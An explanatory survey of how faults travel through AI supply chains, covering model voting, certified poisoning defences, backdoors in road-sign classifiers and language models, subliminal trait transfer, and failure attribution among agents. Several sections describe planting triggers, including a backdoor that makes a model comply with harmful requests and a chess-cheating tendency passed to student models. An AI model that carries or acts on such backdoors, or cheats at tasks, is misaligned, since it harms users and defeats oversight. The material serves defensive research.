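deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that AI models should vote on important decisions. They borrow protocols from distributed computing that tolerate *f* arbitrarily misbehaving members if there are at least 3f + 1 in total. Tolerating one therefore takes four models instead of three, because a faulty member may tell its peers different things while they try to agree. These protocols ensure that the sound members settle on the same answer, but not that the answer is right.

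In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. They present this as a vote correcting one module's mistake, but if the object is a person and the four modules share a weakness, the vote overrules the only correct module. They recommend different designs and training data to avoid shared weaknesses, though they have not tested how well that works. Where one mistake would do far more harm than the other, it may be better to treat any disagreement as an alarm, which here would mean braking.

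### Splitting the training data

Voting can provide a guarantee against faults in training data without assuming that the models' errors are independent. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote, which limits how many votes any one training example can influence.

A fixed formula assigns each example to a group using only the example's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of groups and use the remainder. If they assigned examples to groups in turn, inserting one near the start would move all the later ones to different groups. They also fix the random choices in training, so the same group always produces the same model.

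Adding or deleting an example therefore changes one group, one model and at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may fall into a different group.

Suppose 50 models classify a road sign, and 35 vote for "stop" and 15 for "speed limit". By adding or deleting one example, an attacker can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 20 by two. Ten such changes produce a 25–25 tie. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give ties to the lower number, so "stop" is safe against any ten additions or deletions if it has the lower number, and any nine if it doesn't. For altered examples, the guaranteed numbers are five and four.

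The guarantee is that the answer will not change, but the 35 models may have been wrong from the start. The vote also doesn't identify the bad examples. But if engineers find that one model is misbehaving because of its data, they need to search only a fiftieth of the examples and retrain only that model. Others have used this property to delete data.

The protection lowers accuracy, because each model trains on only a small part of the data. In the results from 2020, the loss depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, 3,000 models together reached 93 percent accuracy. For at least half of the test images, the vote was both correct and guaranteed against 509 additions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs, 50 models reached only 70 percent, and the corresponding guarantee covered nine changes. With 250 models, each trained on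 about 200 photographs, accuracy fell to 56 percent and the guarantee to five changes, even though more models voted.

Later work improved on these guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) puts each example into several overlapping training sets, and another method adds a run-off between the leading answers. There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the underlying training method learns from as few examples as possible.

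Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the approach with smaller individual models on 1.28 million reduced-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Training 16 of these models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classifying 50,000 images took longer with the 16 models, at 78 seconds instead of 14.

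### Voters that share pretrained weights

The counting argument works because each training example affects only one model's vote. Suppose a company divides its own data among 50 models but starts all of them from the same pretrained weights. The guarantee still covers the company's data, taking those weights as given. But an example from the original pretraining may have influenced all 50 models, so tampering with it could change every vote. Even a lead of 35 to 15 provides no guarantee against such tampering.

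Sharing weights among voters can raise accuracy but narrow the guarantee, as a variant by Levine and Feizi shows. All its voters use features that one model learned from the whole set of images without labels, and only the labels are divided among them. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of 50 voters from 70 to 91 percent. However, the guarantee covers only tampering with labels, because the method relies on the images being trustworthy.

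In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a backdoor in shared weights can create inputs that are hard for nearly every voter. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning in all of them, adding more voters doesn't help. They may agree on the wrong answer, in which case comparing their outputs won't reveal the failure, and a spare fine-tuned from the same weights is likely to fail on the same inputs. An operator therefore needs to know the lineage of two models before counting them as separate votes. Even models with different pretrained weights may have learned from some of the same web pages.

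## Experiments that follow an upstream fault into downstream models

When models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights vote on an output, a backdoor in those weights can defeat the vote only if it survives fine-tuning. Researchers can test whether a fault survives by planting one in an upstream dataset or model, building downstream models on the faulty version, and comparing them with models built on a sound version.

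### Road signs in two countries

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a model to sort photographs of US road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They gave it a backdoor that made it misclassify signs with a small sticker on them. Then, acting as a customer who had downloaded the model without knowing about the backdoor, they adapted it to sort Swedish signs into five classes. They kept the network's early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the last three layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs.

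| Model | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| US, sound | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| US, with the backdoor | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish, built on the sound model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish, built on the backdoored model | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The sticker lowered the accuracy of the sound Swedish model by 2.5 percentage points and that of the affected one by 13.3. The fault had therefore reached a product whose maker used only clean data, though in a much weaker form, since the US model got almost every sign with a sticker wrong and its Swedish descendant still got most of them right. On clean signs the affected Swedish model did slightly better than the sound one, which may well be chance, but a customer choosing between them by test accuracy would have picked the affected model.

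Gu and colleagues also tried strengthening the backdoor before the customer adapted the model. In one version, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent on Swedish signs with the sticker and to 68.3 percent on clean signs. The drop on clean signs makes an ordinary test more likely to reveal a problem.

The units that responded to the sticker in the US model also responded to it in the Swedish model. These units were in layers that the customer had not retrained, so retraining the whole network might have removed the fault.

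### Biases that outlast fine-tuning, and some that don't

Even retraining every weight may not remove a fault inherited from pretraining. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain why with a model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. During training, each example shifts a weight in proportion to the value of the matching feature in that example. If a feature is zero in all the fine-tuning data, its weight doesn't change. Suppose pretraining has wrongly given a weight of 5 to a yellow mark in the corner of an image. If a customer's images contain no such mark, the weight will still be 5 however long the customer fine-tunes the model.

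To see whether real networks behave similarly, Salman and colleagues added a mark to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They pretrained models on the altered collection and fine-tuned them on clean images from other collections. Adding the mark to an image turned a right answer into a wrong one more often with these models than with models pretrained on clean photographs. The effect was smaller when they fine-tuned all the weights than when they retrained only the last layer. With all the weights fine-tuned, the other network designs they tried seemed to resist the fault better than the one in their main experiments.

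Marking more of the dog photographs made the pretrained model more sensitive to the mark but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned models. A supplier who measured the fault upstream would therefore have learned little about the harm downstream.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the fault by adding the mark equally to fine-tuning images of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This corrected the bias when all the weights could change, but not fully when only the last layer could. To use this remedy, the customer must first identify the feature at fault.

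Some biases persisted more after fine-tuning. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a model on photographs of faces that included too many old men and young women, and it learned to associate being male with being old. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of young and old men and women. It still relied on gender more than a model pretrained on balanced data did, even when fine-tuning changed all the weights.

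Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They pretrained one model to tell men from women, which ensured that it attended to gender, and three control models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as blond hair. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the model reported an absent attribute. For seven of the 11 attributes, the gendered model ended up no more biased than the worst of the controls. It was more biased for the other four. The gap was largest for bags under the eyes, but that gap disappeared when they fine-tuned on about 4,096 photographs.

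They also corrected bias with small changes to the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20 percent of the people with bags under their eyes, and a model fine-tuned from a popular set of pretrained weights had a gap of 46 percentage points between the sexes. The table shows the results of raising the share of women in the fine-tuning data only. The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

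| Women among fine-tuning faces with bags under the eyes | Gap between the sexes | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 |

Some of the original gap probably came from the lopsided fine-tuning data rather than from the pretrained weights. This makes little difference to a company that only wants a fair product, because the same repair deals with both. A company that cannot collect more photographs can give more weight to some of those it has. In the same test, this cut the gap from 45 points to 17, and the ranking score fell from 0.89 to 0.86.

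Another of their experiments compares the downstream repair with switching to a different pretrained model. The models were fine-tuned to recognise household objects from around the world using 128 photographs, only a tenth of which came from a geographically diverse collection. With a model pretrained on ImageNet, whose images come mostly from richer countries, the correct object was among the top five predictions 8.4 percent of the time. Replacing it with a model pretrained on more diverse images raised this to 13.1 percent. Keeping the ImageNet model and swapping about 13 of the 128 photographs for diverse ones raised it to 21.7 percent.

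Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers of the network. Freezing explains part of the difference, but the association between men and age survived even without it. Another possible reason is that the face model was trained to tell old from young in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so a shortcut from pretraining was immediately useful again. Wang and Russakovsky's gendered model, by contrast, had to learn a new task.

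### The cost of undoing a supplier's choice

A developer who corrects an inherited property may have to give up something else. Hopkins and colleagues studied this using a deliberate upstream choice instead of a fault. They used photographs of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. An upstream developer trains a model to name the type of bird, with a penalty for letting the background influence the answer unfairly. A downstream developer then fine-tunes the last layer on similar photographs, with its own fairness penalty. Hopkins and colleagues varied the type and strength of both penalties and trained more than 10,000 models.

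A stronger upstream penalty worsened the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that the downstream developer could reach. The upstream developer's choice of penalty also affected these combinations more than the downstream developer's choice did. Whether the two developers used the same definition of fairness made no consistent difference.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why. It treats fine-tuning as choosing new weights for features that the pretrained model already computes. Let ‖r‖ be the overall size of these weights. Let ε_p and ε_v measure how much the upstream and downstream models' answers still depend on the attribute that the upstream developer wanted to neutralise, and let η_v be the same measure for the attribute that the downstream developer cares about. Then

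(ε_v / ε_p) × C ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C′,

where C and C′ depend on the features and on other details of the two models. A downstream developer can undo the upstream choice by making ε_v much larger than ε_p, but this requires large weights. Meeting its own requirement strictly means making η_v small, which forces the weights to be small. The developer can't always do both, and the limits on the weights may also reduce accuracy.

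Both the theorem and the experiment allow changes only to the last layer, the setting in which Salman and colleagues found inherited bias hardest to remove. A developer who can retrain the whole network may lose less accuracy. Some of the loss would also occur without a supplier, because one definition of fairness in the experiment requires the model to predict "water bird" equally often on both backgrounds. Water birds made up two thirds of the birds on water and half of those on land, so a perfectly accurate model would not meet that definition.

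### A near-constant number of bad documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few bad documents can harm a language model even when its pretraining dataset is very large. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach it to write gibberish after a particular phrase.

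At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the largest models' training data. A supplier who read a random sample of that data would be very unlikely to find one.

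The planted behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a phrase, was narrow and easy to measure, and any user who happened to type the phrase would notice it. Souly and colleagues did not try to plant more complicated behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in specific circumstances, and they leave open whether that would take more documents.

They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to include a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without the poison.

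Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German almost every time it saw a trigger. When they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the switching slowly became less frequent. The speed of the decline differed between three ways of mixing in the poisoned examples, but they thought three cases were too few to explain why. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

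### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anyone who looked at the right item could have seen the marked photographs or the poisoned documents. In 2025, however, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which no single item looks wrong. It arises in distillation, a common way of making cheaper models by training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

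In the basic experiment, a developer instructs the teacher, for example, to love owls, and then prompts it to continue lists of random numbers. The developer keeps only the answers made up entirely of numbers and uses them to fine-tune the student, which starts from the same weights as the teacher. The student then becomes more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal. A control student is fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher that was not given the instruction.

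A replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found the effect clearly in Qwen, less clearly in Gemma, and hardly at all in Ministral. In one case with Qwen, the control student named a certain politician in about 0.06 percent of answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78 percent. But students sometimes became less likely to name the teacher's favourite, as happened with elephants, dogs and tigers. When asked about animals, the affected Qwen students also gave a proper answer only about half the time, compared with 99 percent for the controls, and a tester could notice that without suspecting a hidden preference.

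The van der Weijden study also tested whether inspecting the data would reveal the trait. A simple classifier for distinguishing the numbers of a teacher that prefers pandas from ordinary ones had a ranking score of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The data must contain some trace of the preference, because students pick it up, so a better inspection method might find it. But a filter that looks for references to pandas would find none, so a dataset can pass such a check and still carry the fault.

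Knowing which model generated the training data may be more useful than reading the data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher improved from 27.3 percent accuracy to as much as 59.8 percent. A student built on a different company's model reached 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control, although it could learn to count letters when taught directly.

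In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a possible explanation: a trait works like a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, and the student learns this adjustment because it helps to predict the teacher's outputs. Adjustments they extracted from one model improved predictions of that model's own outputs more reliably than predictions of another model's. The benefit carried over between two differently trained versions of one model, so closely related models may be at risk too. However, Dubiński and colleagues could not fully reproduce the letter counting with one adjustment of this kind, so the explanation may cover only some traits.

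A developer who buys generated data could therefore check whether the model that produced the data shares a lineage with the developer's own model. If so, the developer has a reason to test the finished model for the source model's known faults, even when the data look harmless.

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on more worrying traits through lists of numbers. One teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The teacher did so on 95.5 percent of such prompts, and its students did so on 23.5 percent and never on other prompts. Students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess attempted to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. The researchers usually trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not only on its text. With text alone, transferring the French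 backdoor took 50 times as much data, and the effect was weaker. They present the work as proof that such transfer can happen and do not claim that it matters in commercial systems.

Other work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the student's adapter. Very small and very large adapters transmitted little, and fine-tuning all the student's weights eliminated the effect. It also depended on the instruction that a model receives before the user's question. In one test, students were trained under Qwen's standard instruction to imitate a teacher model that favored wolves. They later named the wolf in up to 50 percent of answers when given the same instruction, but in only about 13 percent when the instruction was blank, close to the original model's 9 percent. Changing the instruction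 may therefore protect users, but it may also hide the trait from a tester who doesn't use the training instruction.

The replication and the experiments with letter counting, French and chess all used adapters, so they don't conflict with this finding. Nief and colleagues point out that adapters are also common in commercial fine-tuning services. They could not study the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found strong effects, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

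### Planted faults and natural ones

Experimenters can establish cause and effect by planting a fault in an upstream component. If two downstream models differ only in whether that component had the fault, and repeated runs agree, the fault explains the difference in their behaviour. These experiments don't show how common such faults are in the components people use, because the experimenters decide what to plant. They tend to choose faults that are easy to measure and settings where the effect is strong.

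*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a survey from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, distinguishes deliberate poisoning from accidental labeling errors and cites error rates of up to 30 percent in some datasets. These rates show that natural faults can be common, but not how much harm they cause in downstream models.

An experiment by Salman and colleagues comes closer to connecting the two. Models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs tend to classify images containing a pattern of crossed wires as chain-link fences. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model to sort small photographs into ten classes, none of them fences, and then laid the wire pattern over the test images. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards one class, while those of a model trained from scratch on the small photographs did not. The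 experiment thus followed a fault that nobody had planted from a widely used component into a downstream model. But Salman and colleagues had searched specifically for biases that they could trigger by pasting a simple pattern onto an image, so the result doesn't show how many other biases a pretrained model contains.

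## Experiments on finding the component that caused a failure

An engineer with a failing product has to work backward from a wrong output to find the component that caused it, whereas the researchers who planted faults upstream knew from the start which component was faulty. If the product consists of connected components, the engineer can see what passes between them. The basic method is then to replace the components one at a time with corrected versions and check whether the failure disappears.

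### When one replacement is not enough

This method can miss the cause even in a very small system. Suppose a hiring tool should accept applicants with at least five years of experience. A reader program takes the dates from a scanned application, and a calculator program works out the years between them. An applicant held one job from 2009 to 2019. The reader misreads 2009 as 2019, and the calculator has an outdated rule that ignores all work before 2015.

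| Reader | Calculator | Years of experience found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | 0 | Reject |
| Corrected | Faulty | 4 | Reject |
| Faulty | Corrected | 0 | Reject |
| Corrected | Corrected | 10 | Accept |

Both programs must be corrected to fix the decision, so neither is solely responsible for the failure. An engineer who replaces one program at a time and checks only the decision will wrongly conclude that neither is at fault. Checking the number of years gives the engineer a little more information, because correcting the reader raises it from zero to four. But the calculator's fault can't be seen until the reader works.

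Correcting any one of several components can also be enough to repair a failure. Suppose two programs check each application, the tool accepts anyone whom either program approves, and both wrongly reject a good applicant. If two engineers each replaced a different program with a correct one, both would repair the decision and believe that they had found the faulty part.

The Shapley value is one way to divide the blame. It averages what each correction adds over every order in which an engineer could make the corrections. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies it to AI agents, language models that work through a task in steps and often use tools such as a web browser. In the reader and calculator example, the second correction always gets the credit because the system works only after both, so each program averages one half. In the either-or example, the first correction always gets the credit,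 and each program again averages one half. The scores are identical, although the first system needs two repairs and the second needs only one.

In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets of corrections that restore success. They tried this on 24 arithmetic tasks in a system of four agents: a planner, two solvers and an aggregator that combined the solvers' results. They corrupted the number that one or both solvers sent, then put the right number back and reran the aggregator. Correcting one message at a time failed in all eight cases that needed both repairs. When they also tried correcting pairs of messages, the aggregator gave the right answer in all 24 cases.

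But the number of pairs grows quickly. Fourteen suspect messages make 91 pairs. In 90 simulated failures, Li and colleagues used a map of which messages depended on which to skip pairs that could not matter, which cut the average number of reruns from 56 to 25. When they hid a tenth of the map's links, the method found the complete set of possible repairs in only about 55 percent of cases. The method also covers only pairs in which neither message feeds into the other, so it does not cover the reader and the calculator. Li and colleagues also had the correct version of every message, which engineers seldom have.

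### A pipeline that captions photographs

Building a corrected component to see whether it helps could take months. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, avoided this by paying people online to do the component's work. They studied a photo-captioning system with three learned components. A detector lists words for what the photograph shows, choosing from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model turns these words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

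Workers corrected the output of each component in turn for 1,000 photographs. They added objects and activities to the detector's list and removed others. They removed clumsy or nonsensical captions from the language model's output. They chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the pipeline, ran the remaining components, and had workers rate the final captions.

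| Component that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

In the experiment, improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the reverse of what the system's designers had assumed. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting everything, so on average the components look almost independent.

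The causes of errors in individual captions were harder to separate. All three components contributed to one caption that mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a fairly low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score.

Some corrections made the caption worse. The detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With a corrected list, the pipeline produced a caption about a person, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the activities reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. That drop is too small to mean much by itself, but the workers' correct verbs sometimes led to captions such as "A woman holding an office". An engineer who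 tested this correction alone might have discarded it, although it could have helped when combined with a better language model.

These results show which repairs would improve the system's output, which is not quite the same as showing which component caused a failure. The reranker runs last, so a person doing its job can hide mistakes made earlier. Even then, only 80.8 percent of the photographs had a satisfactory caption among the top ten. The workers' corrections also simulate nearly perfect components, so a real upgrade would probably achieve less.

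The full test cost $1,850, or less than two dollars a photograph, which is cheap compared with rebuilding a component that turns out not to matter. But the test works only if people can read and correct what the components pass to each other.

### Failures among language-model agents

Systems of several AI agents seem well suited to this kind of search because people can usually read the messages the agents send one another. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 such systems. For each failure, three experts agreed on the decisive step, which is the earliest one at which a correct action would have led to success, and on the agent that took it. They judged this without rerunning the systems. The labelling took them 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first labels.

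Every agent in the automatically generated systems ran on the same model, GPT-4o, so naming the agent that caused a failure identifies a role, such as planning or checking, and not a supplier's component.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify, from the record of each run, which agent caused the failure and at which step. With GPT-4o, their best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and their best method for identifying the step was right 14.2 percent of the time. Accuracy on the step fell to almost zero for the longest records.

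Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of the same dataset. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) kept the older GPT-4o but gave it a more structured procedure. It traces how information moved through the run, picks up to four suspect steps, then judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. In the table, short runs have at most ten steps and come from the generated systems. Long runs have up to 130 steps and come from a system that people designed.

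| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, best of three simple methods | 51% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, structured procedure | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages in Zheng and colleagues' table are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Each long run would then account for 3.6 percentage points, which is too coarse to rank the newest models. The table does show that a better procedure improved an old model's results about as much as switching to a new model did.

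Other test sets give similar results. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45.2 percent of failed runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it in about half. Failures in long tasks remain harder to locate. The best exact-match score in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) was 63.2 percent on short scientific tasks but 26.8 percent on long software tasks.

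More complete records also help. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this omission made a reliable diagnosis impossible in at least 21 percent of Who&When cases. They recorded 220 new failures in full, including each agent's inputs and a description of the system. Their main method identified the right step 17 percent of the time without the inputs and description, and 30 percent of the time with them. Rerunning the system from suspect steps raised this only to 33 percent.

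### Disputed labels and misleading ones

All these scores treat the experts' label as the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2 percent of the marked steps, and just one expert marked 56.1 percent of them. In one example, an analyst who thought the agents should have searched the web first blamed a different step from an analyst who thought starting with code was reasonable.

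In et al. conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by marking many defensible answers wrong. Some of those answers probably were defensible. But the disagreement over which answers are correct also means that an engineer who receives a defensible answer may still repair the wrong thing.

Labels can also make a test too easy. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a rule that always names the last step is right 88 percent of the time on one set of runs and 96 percent on another. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined 311 runs into which researchers had inserted an error. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, which looked at each step in isolation, found the error in every run. Without the agents' written reasoning, its accuracy fell to 21.2 percent. A high score on inserted errors may therefore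 mean only that inserting them left traces in the wording.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model. It picked the labelled step in 48 percent of short runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that the model contains information about the failure that doesn't appear in its answers. The same worry applies here, since the classifier learned from labelled runs in the same dataset and may partly have learned how decisive steps in that dataset tend to look.

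### Rerunning an agent from the suspect step

Experimenters can avoid labels by testing whether a proposed repair works. They restore the system to its state just before the suspect step, substitute a different action, and let the agent continue. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, a second attempt may succeed even without a repair. Experimenters therefore also need to rerun the agent without the repair, or they may credit the repair with successes it didn't cause. In one set-up in *MASIF* (2026), rerunning without correction rescued 42.1 percent of failed runs, and corrections brought no clear further benefit.

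In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used 62 failures from the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They gave each of 13 models the record of a run, told it that the run had failed but not why, and asked it to propose a single replacement action. They then let the original agent continue five times after the replacement and, as a control built into the scoring, five times after its own original action.

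Grok 4.7 scored highest. After its corrections, the agent succeeded in 55.8 percent of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than in the control runs. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable after Canale and Soulis adjusted for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

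In one run, an agent calculated compensation for late deliveries correctly but sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash made a plausible but wrong diagnosis and changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, whereas it succeeded three times out of five when it repeated its original action at that step.

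Scoring the models by labels instead of successful repairs would have ranked them differently. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the other models, but it came eighth by successful repairs. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43.

Canale and Soulis also had some models watch runs live, without knowing whether the runs would fail, and allowed them one intervention. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections added 45.2 points when it examined finished failures but only 30.6 points live. Three other models showed no reliable difference. Still, a model that explains known failures well may not help with silent ones.

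If correcting a step and rerunning the task succeeds, this shows that the failure can be repaired at that step, but not that the original mistake happened there. For example, making an agent read a document that it had overlooked may make up for a much earlier mistake. Rerunning also requires restoring the earlier state, which is easy in a simulated shop but may be impossible once the system has taken a real action, such as sending an email.

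### Estimating the effect of training examples

Blended components produce no messages to inspect or correct. If a training example is suspected of causing the failure, retraining the model without it is the equivalent of a replacement test. Training-data attribution tries to estimate the result without retraining.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of the examples. If the examples are 2, 4, 4 and 10, the weight is 5. Retraining without the 10 would give 3.33, a change of −1.67. To estimate this change without retraining, a researcher calculates how fast the weight would move if the 10 began to count slightly less, and assumes it would keep moving at that rate until the 10 had no influence. The estimate is −(10 − 5)/4, or −1.25, which is in the right direction but a quarter too small.

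For a model with many weights, a standard form of the estimate is

change in error on the output ≈ (1/n) × g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_example.

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The vector g_example describes how the error on the suspect example changes as each weight changes, and g_output describes the same for the output under investigation. The matrix H measures how sharply the average training error curves. It has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too big to store for a large model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the main ways around this, including approximating H, compressing the vectors and following the course of training.

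*Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, explains that these methods usually assume that the effects of several examples add up. That assumption fails when examples are redundant. Suppose two documents contain the same false statement, and either is enough to teach it to the model. Removing one changes nothing, so an exact leave-one-out test identifies neither as a cause, just as the one-at-a-time test missed the reader and the calculator. The same problem could arise with deliberate poisoning. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant their backdoor, and if the data contain at least that many, the backdoor might still work after any single one is removed. An estimate based on g_example could still rank the poisoned documents highly, but the sum of their scores would poorly predict the effect of removing them all.

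The Shapley value would account for such combinations, but according to *Bergson*, calculating it exactly for *n* examples takes 2ⁿ training runs. Twenty examples would take about a million runs.

Checking an estimate also requires retraining. In the usual check, which *FrED* (2026) describes, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the estimated effects of its examples, then measure how well these totals predict the ranking of the models' actual outputs. A score of 1 means the totals predict the ranking perfectly, and a score near 0 means they don't predict it. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) used 100 retrained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each trained on half of the training text.

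Checking single examples is harder because random choices in training make models differ slightly even when they are trained on the same data. To average out this noise, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 small models to measure the effects of 50 examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed the 20, 50 or 100 examples that its method ranked highest and retrained from scratch, but did this for only four outputs because of the compute required. *Elucidating the Design Space* warns that, because of the same noise, even a method that agrees well with retraining may not retrieve the relevant documents.

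Repeating these checks hundreds of times on a very large model is infeasible. *Bergson* offers a substitute in which researchers train a model on invented facts and test whether attribution retrieves the documents that imply a given answer. This test is useful, but a document can imply an answer without having caused the model to give it.

Attribution also requires access to the weights and the training examples, and a company that buys a pretrained model often has only the weights, or neither. If it can compute with the weights, it could apply attribution to its own fine-tuning data, but it would depend on its supplier to trace a fault into the original pretraining data. The removal test in *Scaling Influence Functions* has a similar scope, because every run starts from GPT-2's pretrained weights and tests only what later training added.

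### Testing where a model came from

A company may suspect that a whole pretrained model, rather than particular training examples, caused a failure. If it has no record of which model its product was built from, it can test whether the product derives from the suspected one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that requires only query access. It uses the fact that a fine-tuned model's outputs tend to stay close to those of its parent.

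For example, an investigator could give the product and the suspected source model the same thousand unfinished sentences and count how often they choose the same next word. Most models complete easy sentences alike, so this count means little by itself. If the product agrees with the suspected model on 700 sentences and with various unrelated models on 400 to 450, the product and the suspected model are probably related.

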